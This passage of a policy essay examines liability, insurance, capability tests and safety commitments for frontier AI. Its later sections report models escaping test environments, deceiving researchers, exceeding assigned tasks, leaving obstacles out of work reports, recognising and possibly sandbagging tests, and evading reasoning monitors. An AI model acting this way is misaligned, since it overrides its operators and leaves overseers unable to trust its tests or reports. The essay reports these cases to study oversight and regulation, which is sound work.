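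Disagreements about AI risk are at least that large. If one expert puts the chance of the catastrophe at 1 in 1,000 and another at 1 in 100,000, the first will recommend an award of $1 trillion and the second an award of $10 billion.

The economist Robin Hanson had earlier suggested limiting the discretion of judges and juries with a checklist of warning signs, such as whether the system was improving itself. Each extra sign would multiply the punitive damages by a fixed amount. Weil told AXRP that Hanson's formula is fairly arbitrary, because it weights the signs equally and many of them are matters of degree. He would be happy for legislators to enact a better formula with terms that were easier to estimate, but he did not think the technical work was advanced enough to provide one.

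Weil's broader reply is that regulation requires even more knowledge, because a regulator has to know both how large a risk is and what to do about it. That is true of a regulator trying to choose the ideal level of safety, but many useful rules don't depend on a precise estimate of the risk. For example, requiring developers to keep hacking tests off the open internet is sensible whether the chance of catastrophe is 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 100,000.

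### The nuclear precedent

Trout's paper on catastrophic losses starts from the nuclear industry. In the 1950s American companies would not build reactors without protection from unlimited claims, and private insurers could not offer enough cover. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 required each large reactor to carry $60 million of private insurance, promised up to $500 million more from the government, and capped operators' liability at the total of the two.

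Congress later replaced most of the government's share with money from the industry. Each reactor site now carries about $500 million of private insurance. If an accident costs more, every reactor operator in the country has to contribute up to about $166 million per reactor, in annual instalments. With around 95 reactors, these contributions would total about $16 billion. Each operator therefore has a financial interest in the safety of every other operator's reactors.

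Claims from the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island cost the insurers about $71 million, well within the first layer. In 2016 the Japanese government estimated the cost of the Fukushima disaster at 21.5 trillion yen, then about $190 billion, or roughly 12 times the American fund.

Trout proposes that frontier AI developers bear limited, strict and exclusive liability for what he calls critical AI occurrences, events that caused a catastrophic loss or easily could have. Exclusive liability means that victims would claim only from the developer, even if another company deployed the model. Nobody would have to argue about how to divide the blame, and all the available insurance could go into one policy. A cap on liability makes the risk insurable, because no insurer will sell a policy without a maximum payout.

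The limit is also why Weil opposes the nuclear model. A law that caps liability at $16 billion gives a developer no financial reason to prevent damage above that amount, just as if the developer were unable to pay for it.

The AI and nuclear industries also differ in practical ways. An industry fund works best with many members. If only six companies build frontier models, each would have to contribute $16 billion to match what a hundred companies could raise with under $1 billion each. Nuclear operators can also share safety information more easily because they run similar plants and sell electricity in separate regions, while AI developers compete directly. And a federal agency has licensed and inspected American reactors from the beginning, so the nuclear industry's safety record doesn't show what liability and insurance could have achieved alone. Trout accepts this last point, since he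 presents insurance as an addition to regulation.

### The state as insurer of last resort

In *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (2024), Trout proposes that the government cover harms that no private insurer could, and that every frontier developer be required to buy this coverage. The price would depend on how much risk the developer created. In the first example, the fee would be $1 billion, equal to the expected harm from the catastrophe.

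The $1 billion fee equals the developer's expected cost under Weil's punitive damages, but the developer pays it with certainty instead of facing a 1% chance of a $100 billion bill. A company with $50 billion can afford the fee. The fee also covers catastrophes that give no warning, because it doesn't depend on a near miss happening first. A developer that halved the risk would save $500 million, provided the people who set the fee recognised the improvement.

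To set the fee, the government would survey experts, including those who work for the developers. Trout would reward them using a method called the Bayesian Truth Serum. Each expert gives an estimate and also predicts how the others will answer. An answer scores well if it is more common than the group predicted. In theory, as long as the others are honest, each expert does best by answering honestly too, even if nobody ever learns the true risk.

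That condition may be hard to meet among AI experts, many of whom know one another. A developer's employees also gain when the fee is low, and a modest reward for honesty is unlikely to outweigh that gain if a lower estimate would save their company $100 million. Still, the government could adjust the fee every year, whereas a jury sets punitive damages once and only after somebody is hurt.

Unlike an ordinary government guarantee, this scheme charges for the protection it provides. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, many insurers stopped covering terrorism. Congress responded in 2002 with a programme under which the government pays most of the insurers' losses above a certain level, without charging them in advance. That kept cover available, but free protection gives nobody a reason to reduce the risk. Giving it to AI developers could increase the risk, because their choices affect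 it a great deal.

Trout's fee would apply before any harm and would rely on the same forecasts as capability-based rules. It therefore loses the main advantage of regulating by observed harm, which is that nobody has to agree on the danger in advance. Weil's scheme keeps only part of that advantage, because the jury can learn from the accident what went wrong but still has to estimate the risk of a catastrophe that never happened.

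### When insurers reduce risk

Insurance can make people less careful because somebody else pays for their mistakes, a problem economists call moral hazard. But insurers can also make their customers safer. The Hartford Steam Boiler company, founded in 1866, sent engineers to inspect the boilers it insured, and owners who wanted cover had to fix the problems the engineers found. Cyber insurers did much less in the 2010s. They competed hard for customers and often only asked them to fill in a questionnaire, until heavy losses from ransomware led many insurers to demand better security.

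Trout's 2025 paper examines what separates insurance's successes from its failures. Insurance has the most room to help when customers would otherwise take too little care, as frontier AI developers might. Whether insurers do help depends on the type of risk, customer, insurer and market. An insurer must be able to see which precautions its customer takes, and must expect not to lose the customer to a less demanding rival.

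Trout concludes that an ordinary insurance market probably wouldn't do enough for frontier AI without government help. He suggests requiring developers to insure against catastrophes but not routine accidents, through a specialised insurer or a mutual company that the developers own together. He would not let a developer meet the requirement with an insurer that it owns alone, because the developer would then be promising to pay itself.

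A specialised insurer could inspect a developer's test environments and raise the premium if agents kept escaping. An insurer with billions at stake might have made OpenAI wait longer before restarting its hacking tests in July 2026, but only if the insurer had known about the earlier escapes.

### What insurers exclude

So far, insurers have mostly tried to reduce their exposure to AI. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for much of the American industry, produced optional clauses that let insurers exclude generative AI from general liability policies starting in January 2026. W. R. Berkley went further with an "absolute" exclusion that applies to almost any use or development of AI, for use in several kinds of business insurance. The *Financial Times* reported in November 2025 that AIG and Great American had also asked regulators for permission to offer AI exclusions, although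 AIG said it had no plans to use them at the time.

Insurers spread their risk by collecting premiums from many customers who are unlikely to have accidents at the same time, but a fault in a widely used model could cause thousands of accidents on the same day. Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon has said that insurers could absorb a loss of several hundred million dollars at one company, but not an error by an AI provider that caused thousands of losses at once.

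These exclusions could hurt even the victims of small accidents. If the hospital's software firm had a liability policy with a generative AI exclusion, its insurer might refuse to pay the patient who missed her heart scan. A large developer could pay $300,000 itself, but a small software firm might not be able to, so it could be judgment-proof even for an ordinary injury.

Some insurers do sell AI cover, but the amounts are small compared with the risks discussed here. Munich Re has insured the performance of AI systems since 2018, and insurers at Lloyd's of London began covering losses from chatbot errors in 2025. The *Financial Times* reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had obtained cover of up to $300 million for new AI risks, though one of its sources thought the true figure was much lower. Even $300 million is 3% of the $10 billion at which Weil says policies tend to be capped, and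 0.3% of the $100 billion award in the example.

If a government adopted Weil's insurance requirement now, a developer whose model could do $100 billion of harm would probably find no insurer, and so could not release the model. The requirement would in effect ban such models until insurers offered more cover or, as Trout suggests, developers set up their own mutual insurer.

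## Which earlier signals could set off a response before harm?

A compulsory insurance rule would apply before a model's release, based on an estimate of the harm it might do. Lawmakers could instead base a response on evidence about the model itself. Four kinds of evidence can appear before anyone is seriously hurt.

| Signal | Who sees it first | Response it could require | Typical false alarm | Typical miss |
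|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability test | The developer and any outside testers | Specified safeguards before release, or no release | The model met the answers in training | Nobody tested for the ability, or the model hid it |
| Unauthorised behaviour in training or testing | The developer | Stopping the run, or holding the model back | A monitor mistakes permitted work for an escape | Staff don't look, or explain the alert away |
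| Near miss after release | Customers, the target or the developer | A review, or tighter access | A user's mistake looks like the model's | Nobody is hurt, so nobody reports it |
| Failed audit | An outside auditor | Repairs by a deadline, or loss of a certificate | Poor paperwork at a careful company | The company hides the problem |

The trigger for a review should be the rate of near misses, calculated from developers' usage figures, because popular products have more near misses simply from being used more. Suppose one agent carries out 20 million tasks with one near miss per million, and another carries out 50,000 tasks with one per 10,000. The first has 20 near misses and the second has five. A rule that required a review after ten near misses would apply to the first agent but not the second, even though the second's rate is a hundred times higher.

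An audit can miss a serious problem even if the auditor is honest. The French company PIP filled breast implants with industrial silicone until officials discovered the fraud in 2010. According to the EU Court of Justice's judgment in *Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland* (2017), the German firm that certified PIP's quality system made eight visits in ten years, all announced, and never checked the company's business records or asked for the implants to be inspected. An AI auditor who reads only the documents a developer has prepared could make the same mistake.

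### Promises that depend on a test

Most capability-based triggers began as if-then commitments, in which a developer promises a specified safeguard if a test shows a specified capability. Holden Karnofsky's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) gives the example of a model that could guide a novice through making a weapon of mass destruction. A developer might promise that if its model had this capability, it would prevent users from getting such help and make the model's weights hard to steal. The developer would have to wait until both safeguards were ready before proceeding.

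People who disagree about whether AI will ever develop a dangerous ability can still agree on what a company should promise to do if it does. If the ability never appears, the company also has to do little beyond the testing. But the developer usually runs the test, judges the safeguards and writes the promise, so it can change any of them.

In May 2025, Anthropic slightly loosened a safety standard it was about to apply. Its Responsible Scaling Policy had defined a series of AI Safety Levels (ASLs), each with its own safeguards. According to Anthropic's own history of the policy, on 14 May it amended a footnote to exclude sophisticated insiders from the threats that the third level's security had to withstand. Eight days later it applied that level for the first time, to Claude Opus 4. Anthropic called the amendment minor, and it did apply the safeguards without waiting for proof that the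 model was dangerous. But the policy did not bind Anthropic tightly, since the company could edit the standard about a week before having to meet it.

### The first model at OpenAI's Critical level

OpenAI's equivalent policy, the Preparedness Framework, has two main levels, High and Critical. A model reaches Critical in cybersecurity if it meets either of two conditions, which are set out in OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026):

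- It can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems, without human help.
- It can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets from start to finish, given only a general goal.

OpenAI responded before it was sure that GPT-6 Astra met either one. On 7 August 2026, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical capability. Acting on doubt makes false alarms more likely but misses less likely, which is a sensible tradeoff when a miss could be disastrous.

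In later tests, Astra scored 100% on a benchmark that measures whether a model can exploit known flaws. OpenAI suspected that Astra's training data had included some of the material, so it built a new test from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently. Astra again did much better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and found and used two previously unknown flaws. In expert-led assessments, it also broke through the defences of a well-protected browser and operating system. OpenAI designated Astra Critical on 1 September.

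The designation required stronger safeguards during development as well as before release, but it did not stop the release. OpenAI delayed parts of its work on Astra, trained the model to refuse more requests, added monitors that can stop a task, and limited the most advanced hacking functions to a small group of testers. OpenAI itself then judged these measures sufficient, and its *Safety overview* (2026) announced the release on 3 September, 27 days after the first warning.

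Some of the evidence for that decision is encouraging. When people tried to trick the models into giving forbidden hacking help, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, an attacker would still have about an even chance of succeeding at least once in eight attempts. In practice, attempts aren't independent, and OpenAI also relies on separate classifiers and on watching suspicious accounts.

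Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that the safeguards may slow or stop legitimate work, including work unrelated to cybersecurity. A ChatGPT user may be able to review the action and continue, but if a business has connected its own software to the model, the task stops.

Even an accurate monitor can produce mostly false alarms when real misbehaviour is rare. Suppose one task in 100,000 involves an unauthorised action, and a monitor catches 99% of those but also flags 0.1% of ordinary tasks. In ten million tasks, it would catch 99 of the 100 real cases and flag about 10,000 ordinary tasks, so only about 1% of its alerts would be correct. Staff who see mostly false alarms every day may start to dismiss alerts, as OpenAI's staff did with one in June 2026.

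By late November, the Critical rating no longer seemed unusual. OpenAI gave it to GPT-6 Cyber, a model built to find and exploit security flaws, and released that model only to vetted customers (NDTV, *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Cyber With 'Critical' Cybersecurity Rating*). It gave the same rating to GPT-6.2 Astra and the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol but made both generally available. OpenAI therefore uses this trigger mostly to decide which customers get which functions.

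### The model that OpenAI held back

In late September OpenAI abandoned its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) summarises a *Wall Street Journal* report that the model had ignored instructions in internal tests, tried to deceive researchers and gone beyond its assigned tasks. OpenAI described the problems more mildly, saying the model wasn't as good as the company wanted at "staying within scope and authorization", or at telling users what work it had done, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026).

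OpenAI responded more strongly here than to the Critical designation, although GPT-6.1 Astra had failed on behaviour, not capability. Before any customer had used the model, OpenAI gave up a product that it expected to be much better at working without help. This is good evidence that behaviour in testing can stop a release without a law.

It was not an if-then commitment, however, because OpenAI's statement named no threshold that the model had failed. The lack of a threshold became a problem when OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November. Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* quotes from the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), OpenAI's report of the new models' test results. Both models did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most tests of whether they behave as intended. But they were more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting their work, which sounds close to one of the faults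 OpenAI had found in GPT-6.1 Astra.

The fault may have been much milder in the new models, and OpenAI had strengthened its monitoring in the meantime. Bloomberg reports that the company had also cut off internet access for models in training. But without a published standard, outsiders can't tell whether GPT-6.2 Astra passed a test that its predecessor failed or whether OpenAI accepted more risk the second time.

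### Anthropic's pause pledge

Anthropic had made the stronger promise in advance. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes Anthropic's original policy, which said that the safety levels implicitly required the company "to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if it could not keep up with the necessary safety procedures. Williams and Freund's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* says the safeguards at each level were meant to keep risk acceptable.

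Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) removed that pledge on 24 February. Firstpost reports that the company told Business Insider it would "no longer abide by" the commitment even if development outpaced its safety measures. The company blamed "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

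The new condition weakens the promise when competition is closest, which is also when a company is most tempted to cut corners. There is still a serious argument for the change, because if one careful developer stops while its rivals continue, the dangerous model still gets built, possibly by a less careful company. OpenAI had reserved a similar freedom in the April 2025 version of its framework, which allowed it to adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

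People also disagree about how firm the old promise was. In the LessWrong discussion *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, one contributor accepts that Anthropic was responsible for the impression that it had committed to pause even if other developers did not. Another recalls more than a dozen conversations in which employees described the policy as such a commitment. Customers, investors and lawmakers may have relied on the same impression.

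The new policy relies more on publication. Anthropic (2026) presents the policy as a way to make the company's decisions more transparent and accountable. The company must set goals in a safety roadmap, report on risks and, in some cases, have outsiders review the reports. One goal was to build an automated system that finds ways around Anthropic's safeguards against biological and chemical weapons at least as well as all the participants in its public reward scheme combined. *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that Anthropic met this goal on 6 October, almost three months early. The work is useful, but missing a goal wouldn't oblige Anthropic to stop training.

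Anthropic has revised the policy several times since. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on 8 July, still has a separate appendix for commitments that depend on competitors. In November the company said it had activated part of the policy shortly before its stock-market listing, according to Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026), an AI-written summary of a *Financial Times* report. If the summary is accurate, some of the policy's triggers still work.

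The same month, Amodei (2026) proposed principles for AI legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He wrote that the danger of losing control of a model depends partly on whether developers are "willing (or required) to hold it back when something looks wrong". Anthropic's experience since 2023 is a good argument for requiring them to. The company did pause some of its riskier training in August 2026, after dropping the pledge, so a developer may still stop without a promise, but it can't be relied on to do so.

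### How tests mislead

A test measures what a model does under test conditions. *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham, Edkins and colleagues, 2025) found that leading models could tell tests from real use much better than chance, though not as well as people could. OpenAI reported that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognizing tests than GPT-6 Astra did.

Suppose a model would misbehave in 20% of real situations of a certain kind, but recognises nine out of ten tests and behaves well in those. It would then misbehave in only 2% of tests. If its successor recognises 99 out of 100 tests, that figure falls to 0.2%, and the developer might announce a tenfold improvement even though the new model misbehaves just as often in real use. Recognising a test doesn't always make a model behave better, so tests could understate misbehaviour by less than this, or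 even overstate it.

The same problem affects tests of ability, because a model could perform below its ability, which researchers call sandbagging. Mowshowitz suspects that GPT-6.2 Astra did this on biology tests. Its scores on some of OpenAI's own tests fell slightly, while Sequitur Research, an outside group, found large improvements. But his explanation is a guess, and the tests may have measured different skills.

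Small samples are another reason for caution. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI set up hacking tasks in which a model could cheat by attacking the systems around the test. Without its usual safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to do so in 56% of the tests, and Astra never did. The difference is large, but Astra's true rate may not be zero. If a model passes 300 independent tests without a failure, its true failure rate could still be as high as 1%, at the usual 95% confidence level, which would mean up to 10,000 failures in a million similar tasks.

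Developers sometimes also read a model's written reasoning to find out what it is trying to do. OpenAI found that GPT-6.2 Astra was better than GPT-6 Astra at evading this monitoring in some tests. One change in a model can undermine both good test results and readable reasoning as evidence of safety, so a safety case that relies on both is weaker than it looks.

Changing the tests can help, but it makes comparisons harder. On 22 September, OpenAI (2026) noted in its system card for GPT-6 Astra that it had updated some of its alignment evaluations and put the model's new results in an appendix. It also kept the earlier results, which lets readers tell a change in the model from a change in the test.

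Outside testers find some faults that developers miss. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, received early access to GPT-6.2 Astra on 26 October. It found that one version, with OpenAI's separate biological classifiers switched off, rarely refused requests for help evading the screening of biological orders. SecureBio reported this on 30 October and received updated versions a week later. The corrected model refused every such request, according to SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026).

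Versions with full safeguards had refused throughout, so the fault was in one layer of protection and ordinary users could not have exploited it. It was still worth fixing because the next layer might fail. SecureBio delivered its final report 18 days after receiving access and four days before the release. OpenAI invited the testers and acted on their findings voluntarily, and a less cooperative company could have declined to do either.

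### What the law can require before harm

The European Commission's powers over general-purpose models, in force since 2 August 2026, are the broadest of this kind, and the Commission can use them before anyone has been hurt. When it investigates a model, it can demand documents, appoint independent experts and get access to the source code if necessary. A panel of scientists can alert it to a dangerous model. If an evaluation raises a "serious and substantiated concern" about a risk at EU level, the Commission can require the developer to reduce that risk, and it can restrict a model or withdraw it from the market.

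These powers have limits. Restricting a model's sale does little if the developer uses it only internally or if its weights are already public. Developers have until August 2027 to bring models that were on the market before August 2025 into compliance. The Commission also needs enough evidence to justify its concern, and much of that evidence will come from tests the developer designed.

The EU's code of practice makes if-then promises firmer. Developers that sign its safety chapter agree to define in advance what level of risk is acceptable, and to go ahead with a model only if its risks are within that level. OpenAI and Anthropic both signed in 2025. Anthropic therefore still has a duty in Europe not to proceed with a model whose risks exceed that level, regardless of its own policy, although it sets the criteria itself.

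California's SB 53 requires a large developer to follow the framework it has published, which gives some legal force to the company's own promises. The developer can still change the framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. It could therefore openly drop a pledge to pause without penalty, though it would be penalised for secretly ignoring one that was still in the framework.

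Illinois has added an audit requirement, and California passed laws on AI auditors in 2026. Audits can lead to a response before harm only if failing one has consequences. Finding that a developer's agents can escape from their test environment may do little good if the developer can keep testing while it writes a reply. The auditor also needs access to internal models and original logs, and some protection from being replaced by a more lenient competitor. Otherwise, the audit may show only that the company followed its own procedures.

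### Combining the triggers

A law could use a different trigger at each stage. It would use compute or revenue to determine which developers the regulator examines, and test results to determine which safeguards their models need. After an incident, the regulator would have to review both the model and the tests.

| Part of the law | Main weakness | What the other parts add | What remains uncovered |
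|---|---|---|---|
| Compute or revenue filter | Misses efficient models and small firms | An incident can bring a model under review at any size | A small model whose first serious harm is irreversible |
| Capability and behaviour tests | Miss untested abilities and models that recognise tests | Incidents show how models behave in real use | A model that behaves well until it can do great harm |
| Incident-triggered review | Comes after something has gone wrong | Tests can require safeguards before release | Harm from weights that are already public |

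For this to work, the duty to report incidents has to apply below the compute threshold. California's doesn't, so a model trained with slightly less than 10^26 operations could cause several accidents and its developer wouldn't have to report them under that law. Extending the duty would add little work for small developers, because they would have nothing to report until something went wrong.

To illustrate how much each part can add, suppose 100 dangerous models appear over several years (all figures here are invented). The filter catches 90 of them, and tests expose the danger in 80% of those, or 72 models. Of the 28 that get through, half cause a smaller incident first, and the regulator acts on 60% of those warnings in time. That stops about eight more and leaves about 20 unstopped. The filter and tests alone would leave 28, and incident reviews alone would leave 70.

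This assumes that a model that gets past the tests is as likely as any other to cause a warning incident. If the 18 models that fooled the tests also behave well after release until they do serious harm, incident reviews would help only with the other ten, which the filter missed. The reviews would stop three of those, leaving 25 of the 28. Extra layers help less when a model can use the same ability to get past several of them.

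Lawmakers also have to decide whether a model stays in use during a review. If it does, officials can delay acting, as the FAA did with the 737 MAX. Automatic suspension avoids that delay but makes every false alarm expensive. Suppose a ten-day suspension costs $200 million and would prevent $10 billion of harm if the danger is real. The suspension is worthwhile if more than one in 50 such incidents would otherwise have led to that harm. Suspending only the function involved, such as an agent's internet access, would lower both the cost and the evidence needed.

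Ball's proposed voluntary certification scheme is also a combined design. It would cover everything a frontier company develops, including models used only internally, which would close a gap in the European rules. It would protect companies from lawsuits over customers' misuse, but apparently not from lawsuits over a model that misbehaved on its own. A reckless company could stay out of the scheme, and rival certifiers might compete by being lenient, though Ball includes safeguards against such leniency.

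Any combined design has drawbacks beyond testing fees and delays. Curl and Rozenshtein point out that restricting offensive capabilities may also degrade beneficial ones, and hacking is a clear example. OpenAI says its researchers used GPT-6 Cyber to find 81 previously unknown Firefox flaws that Mozilla rated as serious, and to develop working attacks on 588 previously unknown flaws in the core of the Linux operating system. The people who maintain this software need to know about such flaws before criminals do. A rule that limits the model to vetted customers keeps it away from criminals, but also from unvetted volunteer programmers whose code may contain similar flaws.
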